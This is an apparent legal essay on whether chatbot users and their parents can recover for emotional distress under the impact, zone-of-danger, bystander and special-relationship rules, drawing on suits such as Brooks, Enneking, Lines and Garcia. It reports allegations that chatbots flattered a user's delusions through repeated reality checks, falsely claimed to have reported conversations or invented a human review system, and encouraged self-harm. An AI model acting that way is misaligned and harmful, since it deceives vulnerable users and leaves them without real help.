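Allan Brooks, whose chat logs Steven Adler studied, sued OpenAI in November 2025. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*, he is a 48-year-old entrepreneur in Ontario, Canada, with no earlier mental illness. He had used ChatGPT for about two years, mostly for things like emails and recipes, before he asked it in May 2025 to explain the number pi.

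He alleges that the chatbot called his ideas about mathematics revolutionary, made up a name for his theory and told him the theory could break the encryption that protects payments. By his account, he asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. He spent over 300 hours on it in 21 days, forgot to eat, withdrew from his family and wrote to warn the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police. The episode ended after he described his discoveries to Google's Gemini, which estimated the chance they were real at close to zero.

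Brooks's complaint alleges financial, reputational and emotional harm. Brooks sues for strict liability and negligence over ChatGPT's design and missing warnings, and under California's unfair competition law, but does not bring an IIED or NIED claim. A paragraph about the loss of "her job and apartment" appears to come from another plaintiff's complaint, so it is poor evidence of what Brooks lost.

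OpenAI can argue that Brooks's negligence claims are really NIED claims, as with Hill and Works. His financial losses may not overcome that argument, since courts also restrict negligence claims for financial loss without physical injury or property damage. OpenAI could also argue that Ontario law applies, rather than the California law Brooks relies on. Within the United States, his prospects would vary a good deal by state.

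### Florida's impact rule

Florida's rule dates to an 1893 case, recounted in a concurring opinion in the Florida Supreme Court's *Willis v. Gami Golden Glades, LLC*. A telegraph company mishandled a telegram, so a man did not learn that his wife was dying in a Jacksonville hospital and arrived only after her death. The state's supreme court overturned his award of damages because it considered his suffering to lie in "the realms of spirit land", beyond the reach of judges.

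Under the modern rule, a claimant's distress must generally result from physical injuries sustained in an impact. Justice Overton explained in *RJ v. Humana of Florida, Inc* (1995) that the rule exists because an impact offers some guarantee that the injury is genuine, and because without one, defendants would not know whom they had injured or where.

R.J., the patient in that case, received a false HIV-positive result and believed it for about nineteen months. He alleged hypertension and mental anguish, and the court held that this was not enough. It also refused to make an exception for HIV tests, because it would then have had to make one for people misdiagnosed with other fatal illnesses. Brooks would be in much the same position in Florida. He alleges that he trusted false information for three weeks and suffered badly as a result, but he does not claim a bodily injury.

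The court would still let R.J. recover for the emotional trauma of any invasive treatment or toxic drugs that doctors gave him because of the false result, if that treatment injured him. Justice Kogan, who agreed with the outcome, objected that such an injury might come months after the careless test and so was not an "impact" in the traditional sense. He thought the court was moving towards the rule in more than thirty other states, which required an actual injury but not an immediate impact.

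When something does touch the claimant, the threshold is very low. In *Willis*, a hotel guard sent a guest to park across the street, where a robber put a gun to her head and patted her down. Her claim would have been much harder if he had not touched her, but the Florida Supreme Court held that this contact was enough and that she did not also have to prove a physical injury. It relied on an earlier definition of impact as any outside force or substance, visible or invisible, that touches or enters the body.

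A lawyer could argue that there is an impact when light from a screen reaches the user's eye, or when a phone buzzes in the user's hand because the companion has written. A court would probably reject both arguments, since they would make almost every sight and every phone call an impact.

Florida allows some claims without physical contact, but the distress must result in a physical injury within a short time. The claimant must also have seen or heard the traumatic event, or arrived while it was happening. In one case, a Miami-Dade jury found a security company negligent for employing a guard with a previous conviction for voyeurism, and held it responsible for a woman's psychological injuries, according to the Miami Herald. Judge Scales reversed the judgment in *G4s Secure Solutions USA, Inc., Etc. v. Golzar* (2016) because the woman had no physical injury.

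The Florida Supreme Court has lifted the rule for a few duties, such as a psychotherapist's duty of confidentiality in *Donna Gracey v. Donald W. Eaker*. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Justices Weigh Nixing Key Emotional Distress Damage Rule* (2025) reports that several justices, led by Renatha Francis, raised the possibility of ending the rule altogether at an oral argument in October 2025. The case concerned a former employer that had enforced a non-compete agreement, and the questions before the court were about intentional conduct, according to The Florida Channel's *10/8/25 Florida Supreme Court Oral Arguments* (2025). The justices could therefore answer them without changing the rule for negligence.

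Trial judges cannot abandon the rule on their own. An appeal court tried to in an earlier case, but the supreme court reversed it and warned that lower courts had no authority to overrule old precedent, according to The Florida Bar.

### The zone of danger

Other states have replaced the contact requirement with a zone-of-danger rule, which lets people recover if the defendant's carelessness put them at risk of physical harm, even if the harm never came. A cyclist narrowly missed by a careless driver would qualify. Someone who has nearly died has an obvious reason to be terrified, and the number of people in the path of any one accident is limited.

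California applied this rule strictly until 1968. In *Amaya v. Home Ice* (1963), a mother watched from nearby as a delivery truck ran over her 17-month-old son. She could not recover for her shock because the truck had not endangered her, according to the California Court of Appeal in *Ko v. Maxim Healthcare Services, Inc.* (2020). Even people inside the zone had to show that the shock had made them physically ill, and some states still require this.

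The students and teachers who were in the Tumbler Ridge school during the attack fit this rule better than most chatbot users do, because the shooter physically endangered them. They would have more trouble showing that OpenAI owed them a duty when someone else committed the violence. Brooks could show a duty more easily because he was OpenAI's own customer, but he would struggle to meet the proximity rule because nothing ChatGPT told him about encryption put his body at immediate risk. He could point to the missed meals, though a court would probably see them as a symptom of his distress rather than the danger that caused it.

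### From *Dillon* to *Thing*

The bystander rule covers people who suffer because they saw someone else hurt. It began in California with *Dillon v. Legg* (1968), in which a driver ran over a young girl as she crossed the street. The trial judge dismissed her mother's claim because the mother was outside the zone of danger, but kept the claim of the girl's sister, who may have been inside it. The California Supreme Court let the mother sue and overruled *Amaya*.

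The *Dillon* court relied on foreseeability, reasoning that a careless driver can expect a child's mother to be nearby and to suffer terribly if she sees the child hurt. It told judges to consider how near the claimant was to the accident, whether the shock came from seeing it or from hearing about it later, and how closely the claimant and the victim were related.

Lower courts stretched these factors. One allowed a claim by a mother who reached her son moments after gunpowder exploded and injured him. The supreme court disapproved of that decision in *Thing v. La Chusa* (1989), and replaced the factors with three requirements. The claimant must:

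- be closely related to the victim
- be present at the scene of the injury-producing event when it occurs, and aware then that it is injuring the victim
- suffer serious distress, beyond what a disinterested witness would feel and not an abnormal response to the circumstances.

The mother in *Thing* was nearby when a car struck her son, but she lost her claim because she neither saw nor heard it happen. She came upon him afterward, bloody and unconscious in the road. The court wanted a bright-line rule, though it conceded that seeing the event makes the distress worse in most cases but not all.

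Restatement (Third) § 48 similarly covers people who perceive, as it happens, an event that causes sudden and serious bodily injury to a close family member.

### Whether a parent can be present by video

In April 2017, Dyana and Christopher Ko were at a youth basketball tournament with two of their children. Their two-year-old son Landon, who was severely disabled, was at home with a nurse from Maxim Healthcare Services. Dyana opened an app that streamed live video and sound from a camera in the house. The Kos allege that they watched the nurse hit, slap, pinch and shake Landon, and that he later lost an eye because of the abuse.

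The trial judge dismissed the Kos' NIED claim because they had not been physically at the scene. The California Court of Appeal reinstated it. The court read *Thing* as mainly a rule about timing, because the supreme court had wanted to compensate people who perceive the event as it happens and exclude those who find out afterwards. The Kos saw and heard the abuse in real time, "with their senses technologically extended beyond the walls of their home".

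Maxim replied that live pictures were not new in 1989. Television had already broadcast the shooting of Lee Harvey Oswald and the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, and the *Thing* court had still required presence. That is a fair point about the technology, but the appeal judges had a good answer: nobody in 1989 could watch their own child at home on a phone. The judges knew of no other case, in California or elsewhere, about a claimant who perceived an injury only remotely. A comment to § 48 of the third Restatement had left the question open.

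The judges said in a footnote that the Kos could not have recovered damages if they had watched a recording after the abuse was over.

A later case suggests that sound alone may be enough. Jayde Downey was on the phone with her daughter when the daughter had a car accident, and Downey sued those responsible for the condition of the road. According to the law firm Walsworth (2024), the California Supreme Court let her claim proceed in 2024 but did not decide whether listening by phone counts as presence, because the parties had not disputed it.

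### Four claimants

The predictions below cover a user in distress, a user who harmed themselves, a parent who read the logs afterwards, and a parent who followed events as they happened. They assume that Florida still applies the impact rule to negligence and that the claimant can prove carelessness.

| Rule | User in distress but physically unhurt | User who harmed themselves | Parent who read the chat logs afterwards | Parent who watched the exchange or received a live alert |
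|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact rule (Florida) | Probably fails | May recover for distress that followed the injury | Probably fails | Fails unless the parent perceived the child's injury and soon became physically ill |
| Zone of danger | Usually fails | Probably satisfies the rule | Fails | Fails, because the parent was not in danger |
| Bystander rule (California) | Does not apply, because nobody else was hurt | Does not apply to the user's own injury | Fails, unless the parent also witnessed the injury | Watching may be enough if the injury happens at the same time; an alert alone probably isn't |

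The bystander rule does not help Brooks, because he is suing over his own suffering. California abolished the physical injury requirement in *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980), so he does not have to show that his distress made him ill. But he must show that OpenAI owed him a duty to protect his mental health, and that depends on their relationship rather than on where he was. He would face the same problem in Texas, which has no general claim for carelessly causing distress.

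A user who harmed themselves has a physical injury and can bring an ordinary negligence claim. The proximity rules then mainly affect how much of the distress they can recover for. Under the reasoning in *R.J.*, a Florida user could recover for the trauma that followed the injury, but perhaps not for months of manipulation before it. In any state, the developer would also argue that the user's own act, not the chatbot, caused the injury. *R.J.* does not resolve that argument because doctors would have given the harmful treatment in that case.

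A parent who reads the logs afterwards resembles the parents in the *Ko* footnote. The result is harsh, because the logs may show far more than anyone watching live could have taken in, and a parent may read them many times. It is harshest after a child's death in California, where a wrongful death claim, unlike one in Florida, does not cover the parents' grief.

A parent who watches the exchange is closer to the Kos' position, but the timing could still defeat the claim. Suppose a father reads his daughter's messages on a shared tablet, sees the companion encouraging her to hurt herself, and rushes home. If she is injured while he is driving, he will have seen the cause but not the injury. If he is on a video call with her when it happens, his claim looks much more like the one in *Ko*.

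An alert is an even weaker basis for a parent's claim. In *Ra v. Superior Court*, a woman heard a crash from the part of a shop where her husband was browsing and believed he had probably been hurt. A sign had fallen on his head, but the California court held that fear of a likely injury is not awareness of an actual one. In *Clifton v. McCammack* (2015), a father saw television news of a fatal crash near his home and feared that his son was involved, but he did not know until he reached the scene. Indiana's supreme court rejected his claim. A notification that a teenager may be in crisis gives a parent the same kind of fear.

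A parent who watches the chat live could therefore have a claim as a witness, while one who reads a weekly summary would not. This would be a poor reason for a developer to choose the summary, because a parent who sees the danger in time may prevent the injury, and a death would expose the developer to a much larger claim.

### Danger and events that last for months

In *Ochoa v. Superior Court* (1985), a mother watched her 13-year-old son suffer for several days in a juvenile detention centre while staff treated his pneumonia negligently. California's supreme court let her sue, even though there had been no sudden accident, because she could see both the poor care and its effect on him and understood the connection at the time.

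If an event can last several days, it could perhaps last several months. It is harder to show that the parent was aware of the injury as it happened. In *Golstein v. Superior Court* (1990), parents watched their son receive radiation therapy but could not recover damages, because they learned only from his later symptoms that he had received too much. A parent who glances at a teenager's friendly chats with a companion chatbot is usually in the same position, because the exchange looks harmless and the damage appears later. Section 48 is less flexible than *Ochoa* for such claims, since it refers to sudden bodily injury.

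The Downey case could help parents who witness the injury but know nothing about the chatbot. The case note *Negligent Infliction of Emotional Distress* (2025) reports that Downey did not know during the crash that the state of the road might have contributed to it, and that the supreme court held she did not need to. By the same reasoning, a mother who sees her son harm himself and finds the chat logs a week later might have a claim. The developer would reply that the careless conduct took place in earlier conversations she never saw, but the neglect of the road also came before the crash.

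It is just as hard to decide when a user enters the zone of danger. A court could start from the first clear sign that the user is at physical risk, such as an explicit statement of suicidal intent. The logs would show when that sign appeared, and the rule would stay tied to physical harm. This is more workable than starting from the first message, which would include every user, or from physical injury, which would exclude most of the people the rule might help.

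Such a zone would still include about 1.8 million people a week, based on OpenAI's 2025 estimate and its 2026 user numbers. Most would have no claim, because the chatbot responded properly or their distress had other causes, but courts would have to sort the good claims from the bad. Brooks would still be outside the zone, since the danger he describes was to his sanity, career and savings.

### The case for keeping the rules and for relaxing them

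The best reason to keep the proximity rules is that they limit liability. In *Thing*, the court warned that unlimited liability for careless acts would place "an intolerable burden" on society. A careless update to ChatGPT could expose OpenAI to claims from users and from their parents, partners and children. Clear rules also let judges dismiss weak claims early, before the cost of defending them forces a settlement.

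An exception for chatbots might be hard to limit, much as the Florida court feared that an exception for HIV tests would extend to every misdiagnosis. If a user can recover for three weeks of false encouragement from ChatGPT, someone will ask why a follower of a reckless online guru cannot sue the platform that recommended the videos.

On the other side, physical nearness was always a rough way to identify people whose suffering was real and foreseeable. It already gave odd results in the street, where a few yards separated the mother in *Dillon* from her surviving daughter. Online, it is almost no help in identifying them. Brooks was in Ontario and OpenAI's headquarters are in San Francisco, but he alleges that he told ChatGPT he was obsessed from waking until he fell asleep. A developer can foresee harm to such a user more easily than a driver can foresee that a particular child's mother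 is standing on the pavement.

The case for relaxing the rules is stronger for users than for their relatives. A developer can identify its users, read their logs and change how the chatbot responds to them. It usually knows nothing about a user's family, and a rule that let every close relative sue after reading the logs could multiply the claims from a single conversation. *Thing* draws an arbitrary line between parents, but it keeps the number of claims small.

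When users sue, courts could limit liability without measuring distance. They could ask whether the user had told the chatbot about serious trouble, whether a reasonable company would have noticed, and whether the harm was severe enough to confirm through a doctor or the logs. Brooks would have a reasonable argument on each point, while a user merely upset by a rude reply would not. But a court that took this approach would base the duty on what the company knew about the user and had offered to do for them.

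## Finding special relationships and undertakings

In some states, a claimant who was never in physical danger can rely on a relationship with the defendant, or on something the defendant undertook to do. In one such case, in Washington, D.C., a clinic doctor told Terry Hedgepeth he had HIV when he didn't. Hedgepeth believed it for five years, until another clinic corrected the mistake. According to his evidence, he became severely depressed, and his work and personal life suffered.

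### A duty that does not depend on danger

The trial judge rejected Hedgepeth's claim because the false diagnosis had never put him in physical danger, and a panel of appeal judges agreed. The full court reversed that result in the D.C. Court of Appeals' *Hedgepeth v. Whitman Walker Clinic* (2011). It kept the zone-of-danger rule for most cases but added another way to establish a duty. The claimant must show that:

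- the defendant had an obligation to care for the claimant's emotional wellbeing, or the relationship or undertaking necessarily affected that wellbeing
- the defendant's carelessness was especially likely to cause serious emotional distress.

R.J. lost in Florida on very similar facts because the judges there wanted a physical impact as some guarantee that the injury was genuine. The D.C. judges thought doctors could now verify serious distress, so their main remaining concern was the number of people who might sue. Requiring a relationship limits that number, because a clinic knows who its patients are and has chosen to treat them, while a careless driver can frighten any number of strangers.

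The court drew on a draft of what is now § 47(b) of the third Restatement. Under that rule, people can be liable if their carelessness causes serious emotional harm in "specified categories of activities, undertakings, or relationships" where such harm is especially likely. Companion chatbots are not an established category. Courts have generally recognised these categories one at a time, so a claimant cannot succeed simply by proving that her own conversation with a chatbot was likely to cause such harm.

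Some of the categories are old. The D.C. Court of Appeals listed Iowa decisions that allowed claims over carelessly handled funerals, births and telegrams announcing a death. One of the telegram cases dates from 1895, two years after Florida's supreme court overturned the award to the man whose wife was dying. The telegram cases help chatbot claimants because a telegraph company was a technology business that dealt only in words. But the company had accepted a single, definite task, and anyone who read the message could see why it mattered.

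According to the same survey, Oregon holds medical professionals liable if their profession treats psychological reactions as a risk and requires precautions against them. A claimant could point out that OpenAI, though not a medical practice, tests its models for emotional reliance and so treats dependence as a risk. Even Texas, according to the survey, accepts that certain relationships can create a duty. Allan Brooks might therefore have a claim there, but he would have to persuade a court to recognise a new kind of relationship.

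### How California and Florida define the duty

Three mothers in California took their sons to a psychiatric clinic for help with family problems. According to the complaint, one psychologist treated all three boys and began treating the mothers too, because he thought the problems came partly from the relationship between mother and son. In 1982 the mothers discovered that he had sexually molested the boys, and two of the mothers sued for their own emotional distress.

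In *Marlene F. v. Affiliated Psychiatric Medical Clinic, Inc.* (1989), the California Supreme Court let mothers sue for emotional distress after a psychologist molested their sons. The mothers had not witnessed the abuse, so they could not recover as bystanders. The court allowed their claims because they were also the psychologist's patients, and he was treating the mother-son relationship that his abuse damaged.

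The court named three sources of a duty to avoid causing serious distress: the defendant can assume it, the law can impose it, or it can arise from the relationship between the parties. Foreseeable distress alone does not create a duty. A doctor who diagnoses a terminal illness can foresee the family's grief, but is not liable to them for that reason alone, even if the diagnosis is wrong. The husband in *Molien* had a claim because the doctor wrongly told his wife that she had syphilis and instructed her to tell him and have him examined too.

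For chatbots, this rule treats users differently from their relatives, since a user deals directly with the developer and a parent usually doesn't. Parental controls could change that. Suppose a mother links her account to her son's because the company offers to alert her in a crisis, and she watches him less closely as a result. If no alert comes, she could argue that the company had assumed a duty to her as well as to him, and she would not have to prove she was present when he was hurt. Her claim would still be weaker than those in *Marlene F.*, because the company offered her notifications rather than treatment.

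Florida requires more. In *Gracey v. Eaker* (2002), a married couple alleged that their psychotherapist had seen them separately, encouraged each to reveal secrets, and passed those secrets to the other as part of a plan to make them divorce. Neither spouse had a physical injury. The Florida Supreme Court held that the impact rule did not apply because the therapist had created a fiduciary relationship, which required him to act for his patients' benefit, and a state statute required him to keep their confidences.

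The judges limited the decision to those facts and left the impact rule in place elsewhere. The Florida Supreme Court later let stand a ruling that rejected a claim by someone named Woodard under the impact rule, although Justice Pariente objected that the ruling conflicted with *Gracey*. A Florida user therefore cannot rely on closeness to a chatbot alone. The user could cite an older test that the court repeated in *Gracey*, which requires that one person place confidence in another and that there be "a trust accepted by the other". Users plainly confide in companion chatbots, but it is less clear whether a developer accepts their trust or only stores their messages.

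### Four questions to ask about a chatbot

These decisions suggest a checklist for a developer or a judge:

1. What did the developer undertake to do, according to its advertising, the chatbot's label and settings, and its staff's replies to people who asked for help?
2. How dependent was this person on the chatbot, and could the developer tell?
3. How likely was it that careless behaviour by the chatbot would cause serious distress?
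4. Who controlled the risk?

The questions about the undertaking and the likelihood of distress come from *Hedgepeth*. Dependence and control help explain the results, though they are not formal requirements. Hedgepeth could not check his own blood test, and the couple in *Gracey* could not stop their therapist from repeating what they had told him.

A California developer would respond by citing *Nally v. Grace Community Church*, in which the state's supreme court refused in 1988 to impose a duty to prevent suicide on non-therapist counsellors. The counsellors were pastors, who may know a troubled person well and matter greatly to them, so *Nally* is a serious obstacle to arguing that emotional closeness alone creates a duty.

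### Pastor, therapist, friend or book

The comparison with a pastor is partly persuasive. Pastors and chatbots both offer comfort without a clinical licence to people who come of their own accord, and the threat of liability might discourage pastors and chatbot companies from providing it. But pastoral counselling involves religious teaching, which courts are reluctant to judge. Unlike pastors, chatbot companies also sell subscriptions and adjust how their products talk after testing them on thousands of people.

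Claimants prefer the comparison with a therapist. Michael Lines, a California man with bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI in July 2026. His complaint, *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, published by Tech Justice Law, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledging that many people use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach". That is good evidence that OpenAI knew how people used ChatGPT, but such use does not make ChatGPT a therapist, who agrees to treat a patient, follows professional standards and can arrange emergency care.

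The law generally leaves friendship alone because people need to be free to neglect or drop their friends. A company that sells friendship needs that freedom much less, and it can decide in advance how its product will behave. These differences weaken any argument a developer might make that the law should leave companions alone because they are more like friends.

The defence's best comparison is to books and films. In Reason's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions*, the law professor Eugene Volokh lists many rulings that rejected negligence claims over films, songs and television programmes. But unlike a book, which is the same for every reader, ChatGPT composes each reply for one person, whose troubles may already be in its memory.

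One product can also move between these roles. A Lebanese father alleges that his 15-year-old son Mathias began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, and that it later acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised death after the boy expressed suicidal thoughts, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A court should classify that chatbot by what it was doing for the user when the harm occurred, rather than by what it did in the first week.

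### Is AI companionship a relationship?

The fullest argument that users have a relationship with their companion chatbots comes from Clare Huntington, a professor at Columbia Law School, in *AI Companions and Family Law*. She starts from the user's experience. People tell companions their secrets, fall in love with them and sometimes feel closer to them than to their best human friend. She concludes that these people are in a relationship, and that the law should respond to it as one.

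She relies on research into attachment, the drive to form close bonds and seek safety in them. In the psychologist Harry Harlow's experiments, infant monkeys clung to a dummy mother covered in soft cloth, even when a wire dummy supplied their milk. The cloth mother comforted them but did not meet their emotional needs, and they grew up badly damaged. Attachment therefore makes people vulnerable even when they are attached to something that cannot care for them.

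Family law already deals with this kind of vulnerability by supporting good relationships and intervening in abusive ones, especially where one person has much more power than the other. Huntington sees a similar imbalance between technology companies and their users. She also argues that companions marketed for therapy should have to meet some form of the expertise and licensing requirements for human therapists.

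Huntington concedes the obvious objection that the relationship is not reciprocal, since the user has only the illusion that the chatbot loves them. She replies that the user's attachment and the harm that can follow from it are real. Her reply is convincing about the harm, but fans can become deeply attached to singers who have never heard of them, and nobody thinks those singers owe each fan a duty of emotional care.

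A more serious objection is that the user's relationship is with a character, and he may feel nothing for the company he is suing. *Hedgepeth* requires a relationship with the defendant or an undertaking by it. The user could point to the subscription, the stored conversations and the company's control over every reply, which are better evidence of a legal relationship than his love for the character.

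Family law is also an imperfect model. It deals mostly with recognised ties such as marriage and parenthood, and Huntington notes that friendship falls outside it. She addresses her argument mainly to lawmakers, although she thinks courts hearing tort claims could learn from family law too. The comparison with family law strongly supports claimants on dependence and the likelihood of distress, but they still have to show what responsibility the company undertook.

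Courts may get little help here from the American Law Institute. Huntington notes that the institute's project on civil liability for AI, announced in October 2024, will cover only physical harm.

### Applying the checklist to three products

The predictions below are for California or D.C. They assume an adult user who suffered serious distress but no physical injury.

| Question | General assistant | Romantic companion | Character labelled "therapist" |
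|---|---|---|---|
| What did the developer undertake? | Help with tasks, unless it also promotes emotional support | Affection and company | Apparently, mental health support |
| How dependent is the user? | Usually not very, but a few users are highly dependent | Often highly dependent | Often highly dependent, and likely to have an existing problem |
| How likely is serious distress? | Unlikely until the user reveals a crisis | Likely if the companion turns cruel or manipulative | Very likely if the advice is bad |
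| Who controls the risk? | Mainly the developer | Mainly the developer, though users may shape the persona | The developer, perhaps with the user who wrote the character |
| Is there a duty? | Probably not at first, but arguably after a serious disclosure | Uncertain, with a reasonable argument for one | Probably the strongest case |

General assistants are the hardest to classify because their role can change. A company whose assistant answers Brooks's question about pi has not agreed to look after his mental health. But if the assistant keeps answering his requests for a reality check, a court could reasonably hold that the company must take care in how it answers them.

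The developer of a romantic companion offers an emotional bond and little else, so the product necessarily affects the user's emotional wellbeing. But courts don't compensate people for an ordinary break-up, and a developer could hardly update or retire a model if every painful change in a companion's behaviour led to liability. A narrower duty makes more sense, covering cruelty, manipulation and careless responses to a crisis, but not disappointment.

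The label "therapist" is clearer evidence of an undertaking than anything a companion writes later. A developer could reply that a user wrote the label, as users wrote most of the characters on Character.AI. This defence is stronger for an obscure character that nobody at the company has seen than for one the company recommends on its front page.

The case for finding a special relationship or undertaking is even clearer for purpose-built support tools. Huntington describes Tessa, an eating disorder chatbot that gave weight-loss advice to a user with disordered eating. An organisation that offers such a tool has chosen to serve vulnerable users on the subject where a mistake would hurt them most.

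Licensing laws may strengthen the case against a "therapist" character. Lines relies on a California statute that bars AI systems from implying that a licensed health professional is providing the care. He argues that a violation creates a presumption of negligence. But by his own account, the statute took effect around January 1, 2026, months after the conversations he complains about, so it would be more helpful to someone whose conversations took place after that date. He also relies on an older ban on practising medicine without a licence.

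### Promises of help

Joshua Enneking died by suicide in August 2025. His mother, Karen, alleges that ChatGPT told him that if he described imminent plans for suicide, the chat would go to people who could send the police. On the day he died, he allegedly spent hours describing such plans. Nobody came because the human review system the chatbot described did not exist, according to Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, an account by her lawyers.

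The lawyers list wrongful death, product liability and negligence claims but no undertaking claim, though one would seem to fit. Someone who starts to help a person in danger generally has to take reasonable care if carelessness would increase the danger, or if the person relies on the help. This rule covers physical harm, including death, so the family would not have to show that chatbots fall within § 47(b). An undertaking claim would also help them distinguish *Nally*, since telling someone that rescuers will come is very different from counselling them.

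OpenAI could argue that it never offered to send the police. On this view, a language model produced a false sentence, and a company does not undertake a task merely because its software generates a promise to do it. The argument would be stronger if OpenAI had prominently told users what it did and did not monitor.

The family could answer that Joshua had no way to tell an invented safety feature from a real one. If he believed help was coming, he had less reason to call anyone else. This seems the better argument, because the false promise may have left him worse off than silence would have. ChatGPT's false claims to have reported Brooks's conversation suggest that the problem affected other users too. Even if a court rejects the undertaking claim, the same evidence supports a negligent design claim, since a developer can test whether its chatbot invents safety features.

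Lines pleads negligent undertaking against Altman alone, based on Altman's own conduct rather than the chatbot's promises. He alleges that Altman personally took over the safety work before the release of GPT-4o, the model Lines was using when he attempted suicide in 2025. Altman then allegedly ordered staff to finish in days a process that normally took months, so that OpenAI could launch one day before a competitor.

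The theory is meant to make an executive personally liable for a duty the company owed. Altman can reply that setting deadlines is part of a chief executive's job, so he did not volunteer for anything. Lines tries to preempt this reply by alleging that nobody expected Altman to be mainly responsible for any of the safety work. If courts accept the theory too readily, executives will have a reason to avoid safety decisions. But it would also be odd if an executive could overrule the safety team and then escape liability because the work was not formally his.

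OpenAI may also weaken its own position with an argument it is making in the San Francisco cases, which numbered 33 by December 2026. According to The San Francisco Focal, the company contends that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, and so falls outside strict product liability. If the judge agrees, OpenAI will avoid some claims, but plaintiffs will find it easier to argue that the company undertook to do something for them, since a service is something one party does for another.

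### Disclaimers and the cost of offering help

Many developers tell users that a companion is software and not a therapist. Such a notice is useful evidence of what the developer undertook, particularly if users see it when they might misunderstand. It is less useful if the conversation contradicts it. Lines alleges that when he wrote "I need you to help me", the chatbot, playing the part of God, replied, "I'm not going anywhere." Small print under that exchange would do little to correct it, especially for someone in a manic episode.

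Some developers may ask users to give up the right to sue. In *Hedgepeth*, the D.C. Court of Appeals left open how far a contract can limit emotional distress claims. It noted that D.C. generally enforces waivers of liability for negligence, but not for gross negligence, fraud or wilful wrongdoing, and that waivers may be invalid where a transaction affects the public interest. It cited a California case in which a hospital made patients sign away their claims on admission. A "therapist" character looks more like that hospital than a general assistant does. Waivers are also unreliable against minors, who can usually cancel their contracts.

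Under the D.C. court's principle, the scope of an undertaking determines the scope of the duty. A company that displays a crisis line has undertaken to display a working number at the right time, not to prevent every suicide. Developers may worry that offering crisis help creates a duty that a competitor avoids by offering none, but this limit answers much of that concern.

The worry is more justified for ambitious features. A company that promises human review or parental alerts invites people to rely on them and may be liable when they fail. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers reported this kind of failure in ChatGPT's parental alerts. A competitor that offered no alerts would not have led parents to rely on them.

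But that competitor still faces claims that its product was carelessly designed, and it has less evidence of care to show a jury. A developer can also limit its liability by describing a feature accurately, including how often it misses a crisis. Companies that advertise protection and then don't staff it face the greatest legal risk. If legislators want to encourage the ambitious features, they could shield companies that run them with reasonable care from liability for occasionally missing a crisis.

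### Duties to people the user threatens

A relationship with one person can also create a duty to someone else. In the California Supreme Court's *Tarasoff v. Regents of Univ. of California* (1976), Tatiana Tarasoff's parents sued after Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital, killed her. According to FindLaw's text of the case, they alleged that a therapist had written to the campus police that Poddar was "a danger to the welfare of other people and himself", but nobody had warned Tatiana.

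The court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they know, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. This is an exception to the usual rule that people have no duty to protect one stranger from another.

A defendant whose own conduct adds to the danger is in a different position. The same court described a general duty to "all persons who are foreseeably endangered by his conduct". The federal judge in *Garcia* found a duty because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk. Much therefore depends on whether a court thinks OpenAI merely failed to stop a dangerous user or made him more dangerous.

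A woman suing OpenAI in San Francisco as Jane Doe alleges both a special relationship and an undertaking. According to the extracts from her complaint in Reason, ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him produce clinical-looking reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and clients. In August 2025 OpenAI's system flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated his account. A human reviewer restored it the next day, although the logs allegedly contained the names of people he was stalking.

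Doe wrote to OpenAI that November, identifying herself as his victim. The company allegedly called her report "extremely serious and troubling", promised "appropriate action" and then did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced charges that included communicating bomb threats.

Volokh doubts that most of her claims will succeed. Her harm appears to be purely emotional, and he thinks free speech law protects much of what ChatGPT wrote. He sees more promise in defamation, which she had not pleaded.

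His list of Doe's claims doesn't include a negligent undertaking either, but her facts are better than Enneking's in one respect, because she alleges that OpenAI itself made the promise, in answer to a specific warning from an identifiable person. OpenAI could argue that "appropriate action" was too vague to rely on. Doe's answer would be stronger if she had put off going to the police or seeking a court order because she expected the company to act.

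The warning in the Florida State University cases is much less certain. A gunman killed two people and wounded six there in April 2025. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, about weapons and when and where to attack (Fortune, 2026). Vandana Joshi, whose husband died, sued OpenAI in May 2026, and the company denied wrongdoing. A survivor, Reese Gourley, has also sued (Cross, 2026).

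OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss the widow's suit. According to Law360, the company argues that it could not have known about the gunman's plans and that it owed nobody a warning that might have stopped him. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that her lawyers have responded to the company's free speech defence. The motion still appeared to be pending in early December 2026.

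If the case is only about a failure to warn, OpenAI has a good argument. It was not Ikner's therapist, and no employee is known to have read his messages before the attack. Joshi has a stronger case if she focuses on the advice OpenAI's product gave, because her complaint is then about what the product did, and *Tarasoff*'s special rule for therapists matters less. According to CyberScoop, she also relies on the company's founding commitment to strong guardrails. That is a weak basis for an undertaking, since a mission addressed to all of humanity contains no specific promise to people on a Florida campus.

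The Tumbler Ridge families have better evidence that OpenAI knew of a threat, because they allege that it had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence. But a broad duty to report flagged users would expose many harmless people to police attention. In a hypothetical example, 100 of every 10 million users are planning an attack, and a detector catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the others, or about 1,000 people. A company that reported every flagged user would then report about eleven harmless people for each real attacker. Courts could avoid most of those false reports by imposing the duty only when a trained reviewer confirms a serious threat, or when a likely victim like Doe gives the company credible evidence of one.

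## The Garcia ruling and the free speech defence

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied several of these rules to a companion chatbot. She dismissed Megan Garcia's IIED claim but let the other claims go ahead. She also refused, for the time being, to accept a free speech defence that developers are still raising in other cases.

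### The alleged facts

According to Garcia, her son, Sewell Setzer III, downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, when the app was rated for ages 12 and up. He chatted with characters presented as a teacher and a licensed therapist, but mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*. One of them, Daenerys Targaryen, exchanged declarations of love with him and asked him to stay faithful.

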